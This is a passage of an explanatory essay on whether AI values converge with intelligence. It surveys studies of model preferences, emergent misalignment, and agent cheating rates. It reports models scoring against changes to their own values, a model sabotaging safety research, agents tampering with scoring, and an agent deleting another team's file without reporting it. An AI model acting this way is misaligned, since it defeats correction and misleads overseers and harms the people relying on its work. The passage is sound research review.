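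Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers two ways an AI might come to share human morality without anyone forcing it to. It might discover moral truths, or adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world. Sekatskaya thinks that if there are moral truths, humans and AIs have a decent chance of agreeing about them, but no guarantee. And if an AI discovered that its designers' instructions conflicted with the moral truth, it would have a duty to disobey them.

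### Are models' preferences becoming more alike?

If intelligence tends to produce certain values, we might expect AI systems to agree more as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found something like this. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer, drawing from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each model, they then gave every event a score, choosing the scores that best predicted the model's answers.

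More capable models had more orderly preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled cases. Mazeika and colleagues also compared every pair of models and found that those that did well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar preference scores than the weaker models did.

A believer in convergence would have predicted this, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Students who use the same textbook will give more similar answers as they study harder, even where the textbook is wrong. To test whether intelligence itself makes preferences converge, researchers would have to compare equally capable models trained on very different data.

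Some of the preferences were also far from moral. GPT-4o, an older model, made choices that implied it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their values had changed a lot, as we would expect if agents tend to protect their goals. More reassuringly, they also gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

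So these results are some evidence about what models will probably prefer if developers keep training them on similar text, but they don't show what every superintelligence must value.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the preferences are as orderly as they look. They took 100 of the original statements, wrote seven versions of each, ranging from the least to the most worth choosing, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, making an option better should never make the model less likely to choose it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

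| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one, and giving models time to reason helped more than making them larger. If models don't have stable values, it is hard to say that their values are converging.

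Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models to act. They first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

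This made almost no difference. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake, and they preferred the version written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman only urged the models to try harder, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models hadn't already been doing their best. The models did write worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the consequences sometimes mattered.

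These rankings mostly did not function like desires, so agreement between models about which outcome to pick is weak evidence that they share final goals. A single disturbing ranking is equally weak evidence that a model is likely to act on it.

### Small changes in training

Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on computer code with deliberate security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Kwon's *Emergent Misalignment* quotes one such answer, "Humans should be enslaved by AI." If intelligence kept values from going bad, a little bad training shouldn't affect a capable model this much.

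Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic's training had taught to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used the model to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage it.

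These experiments are mainly evidence about possibility. They show that a system can write competent code and fluent prose while behaving maliciously, so the level of intelligence AI has already reached doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A defender of convergence can still reply that these models weren't advanced enough. The experiments are weaker evidence about likelihood, because developers don't normally train models on sabotaged code. The cheating case is more worrying on likelihood, since a model could learn to cheat during ordinary training without anyone intending it.

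*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why the bad behaviour spreads. The researchers found that a model can learn to behave badly on the narrow task alone, but only if they add something to the training. General misalignment fits the training examples better and is more likely to survive small disturbances to the model.

So, at least in these models, some combinations of traits are easier to produce than others. This counts against the common assumption that developers could train any goal into a model as easily as any other, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which is about how well a finished mind would work. It also suggests that Railton was right to expect moral traits to come in bundles, though bad traits seem to as well.

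### How often do models cheat?

The newest models also behave very differently from one another when no one has sabotaged their training. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means appearing to succeed without doing the job properly, such as by tampering with the scoring, or doing something off-limits to get the job done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

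Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

These results don't directly address whether a superintelligence with bad goals is possible. A model that cheats may just have learned that shortcuts earn rewards, without having a bad final goal, and a model that rarely cheats in 25 scenarios might still have bad goals that those scenarios don't reveal. The results are better evidence about how likely such a superintelligence is, because they show how today's methods of building AI turn out in practice. Those outcomes differ so much between companies that anyone who predicts that systems built in the current way will behave badly, or well, has to say which company's methods they mean.

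The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found models cheating in tests of hacking skill, although nobody had prompted them to. It used another AI model to look for rule-breaking and warns that the true rates may be higher, because this monitor can miss cases. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), gives rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs.

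According to the same report, AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. Google's own results on Gray Swan's test fit this view, since its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models differ in ability as well as training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the improvement.
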